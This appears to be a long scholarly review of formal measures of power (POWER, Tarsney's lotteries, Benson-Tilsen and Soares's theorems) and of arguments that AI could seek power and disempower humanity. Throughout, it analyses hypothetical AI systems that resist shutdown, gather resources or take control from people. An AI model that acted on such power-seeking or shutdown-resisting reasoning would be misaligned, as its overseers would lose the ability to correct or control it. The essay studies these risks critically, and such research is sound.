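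*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott et al., defines a measure of goal-directedness for causal models and Markov decision processes. The measure can use either a known utility function or a set of candidates. They adapted it from a framework in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and tested their algorithms in small experiments. Fixing the candidates in advance prevents anyone from inventing a goal to fit the result, but the true goal may not be among them.

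### What a high score means for people

Even if someone has correctly identified a machine's goal, they cannot tell from a high score on that goal whether the outcome is good or bad for people. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that a person's values are also an ordering of possible states of the world. The machine's goal is a different ordering of the same states, so the outcome it ranks first can fall anywhere in the person's ordering.

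A gambler wants as many heads as possible from ten coin flips. Three machines each get the one sequence that their own goal ranks highest: all heads for the first, HTTHHTHTTH for the second and all tails for the third. Each result scores 10 bits by that machine's goal, but by the gambler's ordering the three score 10, 0.7 and 0 bits. The second machine's goal is strange, but only the third's is alien from the gambler's point of view, because its top-ranked result is the worst one for the gambler.

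Most features of the world may also have no effect on how a goal ranks outcomes. Yudkowsky describes optimization as putting the things an agent cares about into order, while disorder ends up in things it doesn't care about. In his example, someone sets a switch that will save the world but release one photon of waste heat, which nobody minds. If a machine's goal gives people as little weight as we give that photon, we can't infer from its score what happens to people. Concluding that a high score by an unfamiliar goal would be catastrophic requires the further premise that the outcomes such goals rank highest leave no room for human welfare.

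## Cases in which power and realized optimization come apart

POWER averages over many goals, while an agent has only its own. An agent can therefore get exactly what it wants by moving to a state with little POWER, or lose any chance of getting it by moving to a state with a lot of POWER.

### Three quantities

For any agent in any state, one can ask how much value is attainable for its own goal, how much is attainable on average across goals, and how much the agent actually obtains. The average across goals is POWER, once one adjusts for the present state and the discount rate. The value obtained depends on the agent's policy, but no policy can obtain more than the attainable value:

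value obtained ≤ value attainable for the agent's own goal

An agent that obtains a great deal must therefore have had a great deal within reach. An agent's POWER doesn't limit what it obtains in this way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the distribution of goals gives the agent's goal a probability of one in a million. Even if the agent can collect the full reward of 1 on every step, that adds only a millionth to its POWER, and the rest of the average comes from goals the agent doesn't have.

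Luck is a partial exception to this limit, because when chance is involved, these values are averages over possible paths. A lottery winner obtains far more than the average attainable with a ticket, but an agent can't reliably exceed the limit.

In ordinary speech, "power" can refer to either of the first two quantities. Tarsney notes that it may mean the ability to bring about what you desire, or an ability that doesn't depend on what you desire. He adopts the second meaning because he wants to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals are unknown. He also quotes the philosopher Gallow's objection to the first meaning, which is that if power is the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting.

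### A hub and a direct route

In the following environment, an agent at Start can move to A, to Off (which represents shutdown) or to a hub. A and Off are final states, which the agent cannot leave. From the hub, the agent must move to one of three other final states, h1, h2 or h3. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is so close to 1 that only the final state matters.

The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). An agent in A can collect only one reward, so its POWER is ½. An agent in the hub can choose the highest of three, so its POWER is ¾. Each of the five final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are reached through the hub, so going to the hub is best for ⅗ of goals.

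Start has a POWER of ⅚ because all five final states are still open, so even going to the hub lowers the agent's POWER. In the limit where γ equals 1, no move can raise an agent's POWER on average, because the agent can already reach whatever the move would lead to. Going to the hub is a gain only compared with the other moves, and Turner and colleagues also define power-seeking by comparing moves.

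Now consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 at A and nothing anywhere else.

| State | Attainable for this agent's goal, per step | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hub | 0 | ¾ |
| A | 1 | ½ |
| Off | 0 | ½ |

This agent goes straight to A. It reaches the best of five outcomes by its own ranking and gets the maximum score of log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits. In the hub it would have had more POWER but no way to obtain any reward.

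A second agent prefers h1, h2, h3, A and Off, in that order. It goes to the hub, which is the best first move for its goal, but then picks one of the three exits at random. It scores 2.32 bits if it reaches h1, 1.32 for h2 and 0.74 for h3, for an average of 1.46. If its rewards for the five outcomes are 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0, it obtains an average of ¾ per step when it could have obtained 1. So the agent with more POWER after its first move has the lower expected score.

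Which agent scores higher depends on the baseline. The figures above give the five final states equal weight. If the default is instead an agent that makes every move at random, the default probability is ⅓ for A and 1/9 for each state behind the hub. Reaching A then scores only 1.58 bits, while the second agent averages 2.31, which reverses the order. But on either baseline, the first agent always reaches the outcome its goal ranks highest, while the second does so only one time in three.

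### Having power and using it

The second agent may know which exit leads to h1 and choose at random anyway, or it may be unable to tell the exits apart. POWER is ¾ in both cases.

Turner and colleagues' variant measures power by the best policy the agent knows, so power differs between the two cases. An agent that can't tell the exits apart gets an average reward whatever its goal, so its power in the hub is ½, the same as it would be in A. If it can tell them apart, its power is the full ¾.

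Their example has a left branch and a right branch, with an astronomically large number of actions available. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. With uniform rewards, the right branch has a POWER of ¾ and the left has ⅔.

An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two rare destinations. The right branch then effectively has one destination, worth ½ on average, while the left has two, worth ⅔. If the agent went right to seek POWER, it would give up some of the ability it actually has. It can also gain power by learning, without moving. By the variant measure, its power at the starting state is ½ while it knows nothing, ¾ once it can choose among the three easily found destinations, and ⅚ once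 it can reach all five.

The political philosopher Peter Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of equating having power with exercising it. Vetter similarly notes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that someone who refrains from an action must have been able to perform it. A person who keeps quiet during a meeting is able to speak, unlike a person who is gagged.

So an agent that doesn't use its power still has it. To represent such an agent, suppose it can also wait in the hub forever. Waiting is then a fourth option in the hub, which raises the hub's POWER to ⅘, and a sixth possible outcome from Start. An agent that ranks waiting last but waits forever anyway scores 0 bits, even though it is in the state with the most POWER after Start.

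The same behaviour would score log₂(6), or about 2.58 bits, if the agent ranked waiting in the hub first, because it would then want to keep its options open as an end in itself and would fully succeed. An observer who sees an agent keep power without using it therefore can't tell whether the agent has failed to pursue its goal or achieved it.

Another agent might gain power and use it well. In the original environment, an agent that ranks h1 first can go to the hub and then to h1, scoring the full 2.32 bits. Its POWER falls to ½ when it reaches h1, because choosing one of the hub's options means giving up the other two. Measuring POWER only at the end would therefore not distinguish this agent from the one in A or from one that had been shut down. Losing power by using it is usually less permanent outside the model, where money spent on a factory can bring in more money.

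"Well" here means well by the agent's own ranking. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* describes an agent's power as essentially a capacity, and notes that neither having nor using power is inherently wrong. Power over other people may even benefit them. Whether it does depends on what the agent uses it for, which POWER doesn't measure.

### Aims that end the agent's own options

Suppose that A is the aftermath of an explosion that destroys the agent and everything around it. The numbers stay the same. An agent that wants only this explosion goes to A, which leaves it with no options, and scores 2.32 bits. It has no further use for power because the explosion was all it wanted.

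The score can be far higher. In a game that lasts up to a million steps, suppose an agent can quit at any step but gets a reward only if it quits at step 436. Its best policy is to quit then, giving up 999,564 later chances to quit. If every quitting time has equal weight, this policy scores about 19.9 bits.

In the essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner conjectures that goals which conflict with what people want tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. An exception is an "evil" goal of harming people as an end in itself. The best policy for this goal is catastrophic, but the harm is the aim rather than a by-product of gaining power. Turner regards such goals as unrealistic and expects that agents would usually take control from people only to serve some other goal.

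The essay also mentions a goal for which doing nothing is the only optimal policy. An agent with this goal wouldn't do what people want, but it would be harmless and would fully achieve its goal. Another example is an AI system that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The system need not gain power or bring about an outcome that ranks highly under its goal.

The explosion example may be unrepresentative, because the agent can reach A in a single step. Most destructive plans need materials, money and time, so an agent with a destructive goal would often have to gain power first. If A were accessible only through the hub, the hub would lead to four final states and have a POWER of ⅘. An agent that wanted A would have to go there, as would every other agent that didn't rank Off first. How often a destructive goal requires gaining power depends on what the agent can already reach,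 and a system that people have put in charge of something dangerous may not need any more power.

### When more power serves every goal

Under some conditions, an agent can't lose by choosing more power, whatever its goal. Tarsney describes these conditions in terms of lotteries, meaning the probabilities an agent's choice of strategy can give to each possible outcome. In his simplest definition, one option gives more power than another if it makes available all the same lotteries and at least one more.

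Suppose that the hub also led to A, and an agent had to choose between the hub and going directly to A. The hub would then give more power by this definition. An agent with random goals would be more likely to choose the hub, but not certain to, because an agent that wanted A would have no reason to prefer either route. (Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, so a longer route costs them nothing.)

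Under a stricter definition, the more powerful option must expand the available lotteries in every direction. Money or computing power might do this if it improved the agent's chances of achieving anything it tried. Tarsney proves that a random agent then chooses the more powerful option with probability 1, because whatever it prefers, it can make a better outcome slightly more likely at the expense of a worse one. Under this definition, more power always lets the agent better achieve its own goal.

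Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that either definition can rank, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, neither can rank A and the hub in the original choice, because the two have no outcomes in common. Under a third definition, they can be ranked by whether one set of lotteries would contain the other after the outcomes are relabelled, regardless of which outcomes are available. If A and h1 trade labels, what an agent can do in A becomes part of what it can do in the hub, so the hub gives more power.

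The third definition covers more choices but supports a weaker conclusion. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option, and may be no more likely. Tarsney demonstrates this with a choice between going up and going down:

| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | ½ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| Down, first lottery | ⅓ | ½ | ⅙ |
| Down, second lottery | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |

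Going down gives more power, because switching the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery available above into the first lottery available below. But an agent prefers to go up whenever it likes outcome 1 better than outcome 2, which is true of a random agent half the time. The second lottery below benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

### When most goals favour less POWER

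In the hub environment, the move that leads to the most POWER is also best for most goals. Turner and colleagues use a small environment where the two differ to show that seeking POWER can be a detour. One action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and the other to a state with a POWER of ⅔, but the second action is best for two thirds of goals. From the first state, an agent can reach every long-run destination it could reach from the second, and one more.

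One layout with these properties has three rooms, X, Y and Z, in a row. The agent can stay in any room or move from X to Y and from Y to Z, but it can't go back. It starts by entering X or Y. Entering X leaves three rooms to choose from and entering Y leaves two, hence ¾ and ⅔. But X is the best room for only a third of goals. For the others, entering X first means spending a step in a worse room before heading for a better one.

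An agent that cared only about its long-run average reward would be indifferent to the short detour. But Turner and colleagues define optimal policies at γ = 1 as those that remain optimal as γ approaches 1, and for any γ below 1 the lost step matters. POWER is higher in X because agents with the third of goals that favour X would permanently lose a better room by skipping it, while agents with other goals would lose only a step by passing through.

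In an online discussion of the paper, a critic extended the problem to a longer chain of states. An agent can stay in its present state or move on to the next, it can never go back, and the last state represents shutdown. The critic compared it to a car on a one-way street. With five states and uniform rewards, the figures as γ approaches 1 are:

| State | POWER | Goals for which moving on is best |
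|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅚ | ⅘ |
| 2 | ⅘ | ¾ |
| 3 | ¾ | ⅔ |
| 4 | ⅔ | ½ |
| 5 (shutdown) | ½ | – |

In each of the first three states, staying put preserves the most POWER, but moving on is better for most goals. The critic asked which condition of the theorems this environment violates, because the paper's abstract seemed to imply that optimal policies would tend to seek power.

Turner replied that agents in the chain still tend to avoid shutdown. The last state is best under only one goal in five, so most agents stop before it, even though they keep giving up POWER on the way. He also identified the condition that the chain violates. The two actions must lead to separate sets of long-run destinations, but in the chain these sets overlap, because an agent that stays in state 1 can still go to all the later states. Shutdown meets the condition automatically, since an agent that has been shut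 down can't reach any destination that a running agent can.

Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this better, and said the chain shows that seeking power and being optimal for most goals don't always coincide. His reply supports the conclusion about shutdown, but not the broader idea that most goals favour gaining or keeping POWER at each step. That idea fails wherever an agent can reach the same destinations by a longer route. The critic still objected that the paper gave no simple description of the environments it covers. Turner answered that he could apply the theorems to almost any environment he wanted to think about.

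They had a similar disagreement about the robot and the vase. The critic argued that for every goal that favours an intact vase there is a matching goal that favours a broken one, and that many other goals favour neither. Turner clarified that he claimed only that most agents wouldn't break the vase *immediately*. They might well break it later. So an agent can keep an option open for a long time and still eventually use it to do damage.

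The hub environment contains all four combinations of gaining power and reaching a preferred outcome:

| Combination | What the agent does | POWER after its first move | Score, with equal weights | An example outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains power and reaches its target | Ranks h1 first and goes there through the hub | ¾ | 2.32 bits | A machine gathers money and spends it effectively on its goal |
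| Gains power but uses it badly or not at all | Ranks h1 first, goes to the hub and exits at random | ¾ | 1.46 bits on average | A machine gathers money and wastes it |
| Gives up power and reaches its target | Ranks A first and goes there directly | ½ | 2.32 bits | A machine causes the one explosion it wants and is destroyed by it |
| Gives up power and misses its target | Ranks Off last but blunders into it | ½ | 0 bits | A machine breaks itself by accident before achieving anything |

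## The catastrophe argument that rests on power gain

One version of the argument for catastrophe holds that AI systems with almost any kind of faulty goal will gather power, and that people will lose theirs as a result. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides this argument into six steps. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how having power over people would help them.

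Each step is a claim about what will happen by 2070. The probabilities are Carlsmith's, and each is conditional on the earlier steps holding. The labels come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which uses a version of the argument that Carlsmith published in 2025.

| Step | Claim | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
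| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
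| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically have. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. His low and high estimates for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. The numbers are therefore more useful for showing which steps he doubts than for measuring the risk.

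### Where a theorem could help

A theorem about power can help support one link in the argument, between having a faulty objective and having a reason to seek power. This link supports both the alignment difficulty step and the power-seeking step. Carlsmith calls it instrumental convergence and cites Turner and colleagues for a formal version of a similar argument.

Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. The fault could do serious harm without threatening humanity's whole future. The danger would be much greater if the system also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped people from taking back control of the grid. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean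 up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

Carlsmith treats the link as an empirical claim that could be false. The grid system might plan cleverly but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training discouraged them. He thinks this could be hard to arrange, since the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it could recognize.

The theorems about optimal policies support the claim that power would be useful for most goals. They don't cover whether anyone will build systems that seek power, or whether an attempt to gain it would succeed. Carlsmith stresses that a system can seek power without getting it. To succeed, it might need computing power, money and secrecy, and people would probably respond to early failures with recalls, laws or bans. He notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still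 very far from the loss of all human power.

### Amodei's objection and the replies

Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, objected to people who treat this kind of reasoning as proof that AI will destroy humanity. He considered it a vague argument about incentives that rests on many hidden assumptions. One is that an AI model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal by whatever means serve it best. Amodei said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex. He still thought power-seeking could be a real risk and offered what he considered a more moderate argument for that view.

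The objection applies less to Carlsmith than to people who claim certainty. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system's objectives are simple or constant, or that it maximizes expected utility. He also says that his concept of planning is one of the places where the argument is most likely to be misleading.

One critic of Amodei replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, seen in markets, biology and computer security, and doesn't depend on how anyone designs an AI system. On this view, current systems are a poor test because they aren't very powerful. A system that didn't seek power in some form would be too weak to do what people wanted. Even if someone built a strong enough system that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

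A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a system that writes software. It might recognize that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program, because training would have shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. He granted that a system that sought power might be stronger, but said that the argument that people have reasons to build such a system recklessly was separate from the one Amodei had criticized.

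If the danger comes from competition between builders, the six-step argument depends more on the incentives people face and less on what a typical system would do. Even if the critic is right that powerful systems will gather more power, people won't necessarily have less.

### From a machine's gain to a human loss

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales) distinguishes two kinds of power that are easy to confuse here: power *over* people, which is the ability to make them do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and power *to* do things, which is the ability to carry out a broad range of actions. If a machine gains illegitimate power over people, they lose power by definition. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the cured patients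 may be able to do more too.

POWER is also a measure of what an agent can do. Its model has only one agent, so people can appear only as part of that agent's surroundings. Turner and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They describe this as an extrapolation from their results and admit that they have no formal account of whether an agent that seeks POWER usually leaves others with less, or of what would make that happen.

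In a 2022 sequel, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results beyond optimal policies and suggested that training may eventually produce real-world agents that seek power over humans. The claim about power "over" humans again goes beyond the mathematics, which concerns the options a single decision procedure tends to choose.

An example with two agents shows what is missing. Suppose a person can settle at any one of four sites, and a machine at any one of two others. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, so a choice among n sites again gives a POWER of n/(n + 1). The machine then gains access to three more sites.

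| How the machine gains three sites | Machine's POWER | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Before any gain | ⅔ | ⅘ |
| It fences off three of the person's sites for itself | ⅚ | ½ |
| It finds three new sites that only it can reach | ⅚ | ⅘ |
| It opens three new sites that both can use freely | ⅚ | ⅞ |

The machine's POWER rises by the same amount in all three cases, while the person's falls, stays the same or rises. So we could predict the machine's gain perfectly with a theorem and still not know the effect on the person. Even when the machine takes the person's sites, it gains about 0.17 while the person loses 0.30, because going from four options to one lowers POWER more than going from two to five raises it.

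Some researchers have studied human power directly using empowerment, an older measure based on how many states someone can reach. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent that minimized a human player's empowerment became an adversary, and others in which agents that maximized human empowerment became helpful. These experiments suggest that disempowering people would be harmful, but they don't show that an agent seeking its own power would disempower them, because human empowerment was itself the agent's target.

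### Scarcity, shutdown and trade

The missing premise is that the machine gains at people's expense. This is most plausible when both need the same limited resource. As Bales points out, a new mining technology can increase the supply of a metal for everyone, but someone who steals metal, or buys up the easily reached deposits, leaves less for others. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which a machine trying to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

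An agent may also take things it can't use. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the hiders' walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it, though they had no direct use for it. However, the rules made the two teams opponents, so while the experiment shows how rivals treat resources, it doesn't show whether machines and people would be rivals.

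Shutdown is a clearer case of conflict. If a machine prevents people from turning it off, it keeps its own options by taking away one of theirs. People can still do everything else they could do before, but they have lost an option that helped protect the others. In the example with the sites, a person who could switch off the machine could stop it from putting up fences.

Even here, whether there is conflict depends on the circumstances. A machine has no need to resist people who don't want to turn it off, and making itself useful may be a safer way to stay on than fighting. Bales makes a similar point about human labour. Countries sometimes go to war to get what other countries produce, but trade is often cheaper and less risky. A machine that used force would invite retaliation from people, who might have other AI systems on their side.

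Delegation can also increase power on both sides. Suppose a shop owner lets a machine manage the stock and gives it a budget. The machine can now do more, and so can the owner, who has time for other things. But if the machine can refuse to return the budget, the arrangement becomes a conflict over control.

Bales finds a further condition in the argument that machines would seek power over people. Controlling people is worth the effort only if the machine can use their labour or they pose a threat to it. A weak machine couldn't control anyone, while a sufficiently advanced one might do all the work better itself and face no threat from people. The argument therefore works best for machines of intermediate ability, but Bales notes that this intermediate range may not exist, because any machine able to control people might already be too advanced to need to.

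A machine competing for resources could take the land or energy people live on, even if it had no interest in people. Whether it would want that much depends on its goals. In Bales's example, a trading system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. He thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind.

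### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes three things it might mean for machines to gain power at people's expense. Domination occurs when machines have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent, and for its benefit, has power over the players without dominating them. Incapacitation occurs when people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food, find shelter or form relationships. Disenfranchisement occurs when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

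An AI system might pay people well to work for it and dominate them in some respects while leaving them able to live good lives. It might also disenfranchise people without taking anything they already have. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. People continue to flourish but have a say in almost nothing that happens.

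This outcome could result from self-interest as well as kindness. Machines with no concern for human welfare might still leave Earth alone if people had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. Bales says it is debatable whether to call this disempowerment, since people could still create a flourishing society of their own.

Carlsmith's disempowerment step is closest to disenfranchisement on a global scale. But "disempowerment" sounds alarming in large part because it suggests incapacitation, and an argument that people will be disenfranchised doesn't automatically show that they will be incapacitated. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if machines far surpass people and pursue goals without limit, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

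Disenfranchisement could still make worse outcomes more likely. Today, people who want humanity to survive make many important decisions. If machines that didn't care about human welfare made those decisions instead, one safeguard against extinction would disappear.

### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control without any machine trying to take it, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues discussed in 2025 as gradual disempowerment. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, this could happen even if AI systems did what their users and developers wanted. People would voluntarily give the systems more and more power, until the systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. According to the same piece, humanity would probably not survive this for long.

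The shop owner's arrangement suggests how a series of sensible decisions could have this result. If machines manage stock better than people do, an owner who refuses to use one may lose customers to competitors who do. Each owner might be free to take back control but unable to do it alone and stay in business. Over time, people might also lose the skills needed to run the shops themselves. Bales mentions a related possibility, that the growing use of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape.

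This scenario doesn't fit Carlsmith's six steps. The power-seeking step requires systems to seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, but here the systems may do exactly what their users ask. Theorems about which actions are optimal for most goals are also of little use here, because people hand over the power without the machines having to choose it. So evidence that AI systems don't seek power would weaken Carlsmith's argument, but it wouldn't rule out the same loss happening this way.

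Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be the right path for humanity, provided people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. Gradual disempowerment also complicates this idea of consent, because people may agree to each step without ever agreeing to the overall result.

### Whether it matters how machines use their power

If the catastrophe is domination, the argument can be made almost without saying what machines would do with their power. On an account that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone who can control others at will may dominate them without ever exercising that control. If machines ran the economy and the armed forces and could safely ignore human interests, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense even if they never gave an order.

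Measuring a person's POWER raises a similar issue, because what the person can achieve depends on what the machine will do. Suppose the machine in the earlier example can fence off any three of the person's four sites but never will. If the measure uses the machine's actual behaviour, the person's POWER is still ⅘. It would fall to ⅕, the average of the lowest of four draws, if the machine were going to fence off the three sites the person liked best. A measure that assumes the worst gives ⅕ as soon as the machine can build the fences, even if it never will.

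The disempowerment step requires more than this vulnerability, because people must lose control permanently. Unless they become too dependent on machines to want control back, or unable to take it, the machines must keep stopping them from regaining it. This is already a claim about how machines would use their power, though a modest one. It could be true whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or to compute digits of pi.

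The catastrophe step also requires a claim about value. Thorstad lists several reasons someone might reject it, including the view that humanity's successors could be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith acknowledges that losing control would be much less bad if the systems that took over created a good future. He doubts that intelligence alone would lead them to do so, because a program built to lose at chess doesn't come to see winning as right when it becomes more intelligent.

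One could avoid this issue by holding that human control over the future is so valuable that losing it is a catastrophe whatever happens next. One would then not need to predict what the machines would do, but this moral position is controversial, and Carlsmith doesn't rely on it. He is concerned that people could lose control before they understand the alternatives well enough to choose between them, and he doesn't rest his case on humans having a deep right to power over the AI systems they build.

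His 95% for the catastrophe step therefore depends partly on a guess about what the systems would do with the future, and he says he hasn't thought about this step very much. For the guess to be right, systems that take power from people must usually have goals that leave little room for what people value, but they don't need to have any particular goal, such as making paperclips.

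## The catastrophe argument that rests on reaching an alien goal

Carlsmith's argument is about machines taking power from people, and it requires only a rough guess about what the machines do with that power. Another argument starts from what a machine would do if nobody could stop it. In Muehlhauser and Helm's short version, a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than people that we couldn't stop it from achieving its goals, and the result could be disastrous if those goals differ from ours.

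The step from "differ" to "disastrous" needs filling in. Two neighbours may want different things from a park, a pond and a playground, and both be happy with a park that has room for each. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

| Premise | Claim | A case in which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Strong steering | The machine can bring about outcomes near the top of its own ranking, across much of the world | A chess program that controls only a chessboard |
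| Different ranking | The machine ranks outcomes differently from people | A machine that wants exactly what people want |
| Exclusion | The outcomes it ranks highest, or the best ways of reaching them, leave out what people need | A machine that wants one statue on the Moon and can put it there cheaply |
| Persistence | The machine keeps the goal until the harm is done | A machine that drops the goal after an hour |

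Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, only partly supports the premise about different rankings. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* reconstructs the case for existential risk from this thesis and the claim that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. It follows that such a machine *might* have a goal at odds with human existence. Bostrom notes that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build. He worries about likelihood because he thinks a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one with human-like values. By the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Convergence?*, he held that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating machine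 superintelligence.

### Why a nearly right goal might not be good enough

Yudkowsky defends the exclusion premise in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He claims that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a strange future, such as a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and trades he couldn't begin to understand, but he expects with very high probability that a future without such goals would be dull.

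Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about. It would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one kind of omission would ruin the future, but he doesn't think every omission would.

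Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not notice that something had gone wrong, because by its own standard nothing would have. He regards human boredom as one algorithm that evolution happened to produce. He thinks most possible maximizers would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. In his view, valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them.

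That last claim is too strong as a general rule. *On the fragility of values* gives the counterexample of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in huge quantities although nobody tries to maximize it. A machine might also keep some of what people value as a by-product, but people couldn't rely on this if the machine kept looking for more efficient methods. The paper also suggests that people value some things, perhaps including autonomy, only as a means, in which case leaving them off a list of final values would lose nothing.

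Yudkowsky says the full defence of his thesis is spread across about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. The essay's examples make it plausible that one omission could be fatal, but they include no estimate of how likely anyone is to build a machine with such an omission.

### People as obstacles and as materials

Some goals are incompatible with human survival by their content. If a machine turns as much matter as possible into paperclips, it leaves none for people to live on. But a machine that wants a statue on the Moon can fully achieve its goal in a world where people flourish. Any threat it poses to them comes from its methods, so the argument needs instrumental convergence here. The machine might act against people because they could try to remove the statue. It might also use their land and energy to guard the statue or to keep checking that it is still there, as Bostrom's machine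 keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), scenarios in which AI wants to get rid of humans commonly assume instrumental convergence. It cites Yudkowsky and Soares (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025), Omohundro, and Bostrom.

Whether power gain is a separate premise depends on how much power the machine starts with. A machine that people have already put in charge of enough factories or weapons may not need to gain more. If a machine starts with little power, and more would help it achieve its goal, its reason to gain power follows from its goal and its circumstances. This inference doesn't require averaging over other goals, because only the value attainable for the machine's own goal counts.

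The motive to gain power follows from the other premises, but success does not, since a machine can seek power without getting it, as Carlsmith stressed. The premise about strong steering assumes that the machine succeeds. Its ability to gain power therefore needs a separate argument, unless people hand the power over.

### An agent acting over many regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, worked out the part about motive mathematically. Their model is a universe of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region. It also divides a shared pool of resources, which can include technology as well as energy or matter, among the regions. Its available actions in a region depend on the resources it assigns there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Regions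 affect one another only through the shared pool.

The agent gives each region's final state a number and follows the feasible plan with the highest sum. It is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same number, so anything it does there is purely a means to something else.

The theorems use the idea of a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they later return the energy used to make them. One case to consider is an agent that is indifferent to a region offering a cheap lunch.

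- Theorem 1: if the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves spare, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 2: if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region.

To prove Theorem 2, let u be the best total the agent can get from the other regions without any help from this one. A plan that takes nothing from this region yields at most u plus a constant for the region itself, which is the same whatever happens there. The plan that uses the cheap lunch yields more than that, so no plan that takes nothing can be optimal.

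Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the numbers it gives to the region's best and worst states. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if

total elsewhere with the region's resources > u + Δ

Suppose the agent can get 100 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 20, the agent will take the resources. If it can change the agent's utility by 40, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not take them.

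These results concern one agent with one set of preferences, whereas the work of Turner and colleagues considers distributions of goals or counts how many reward functions favor an option. Applying the theorems therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goal. They cover every optimal plan of an agent that cares little about a region, but they do not establish how many agents would care little about the region where people live. They guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region, which might be a harmless amount.

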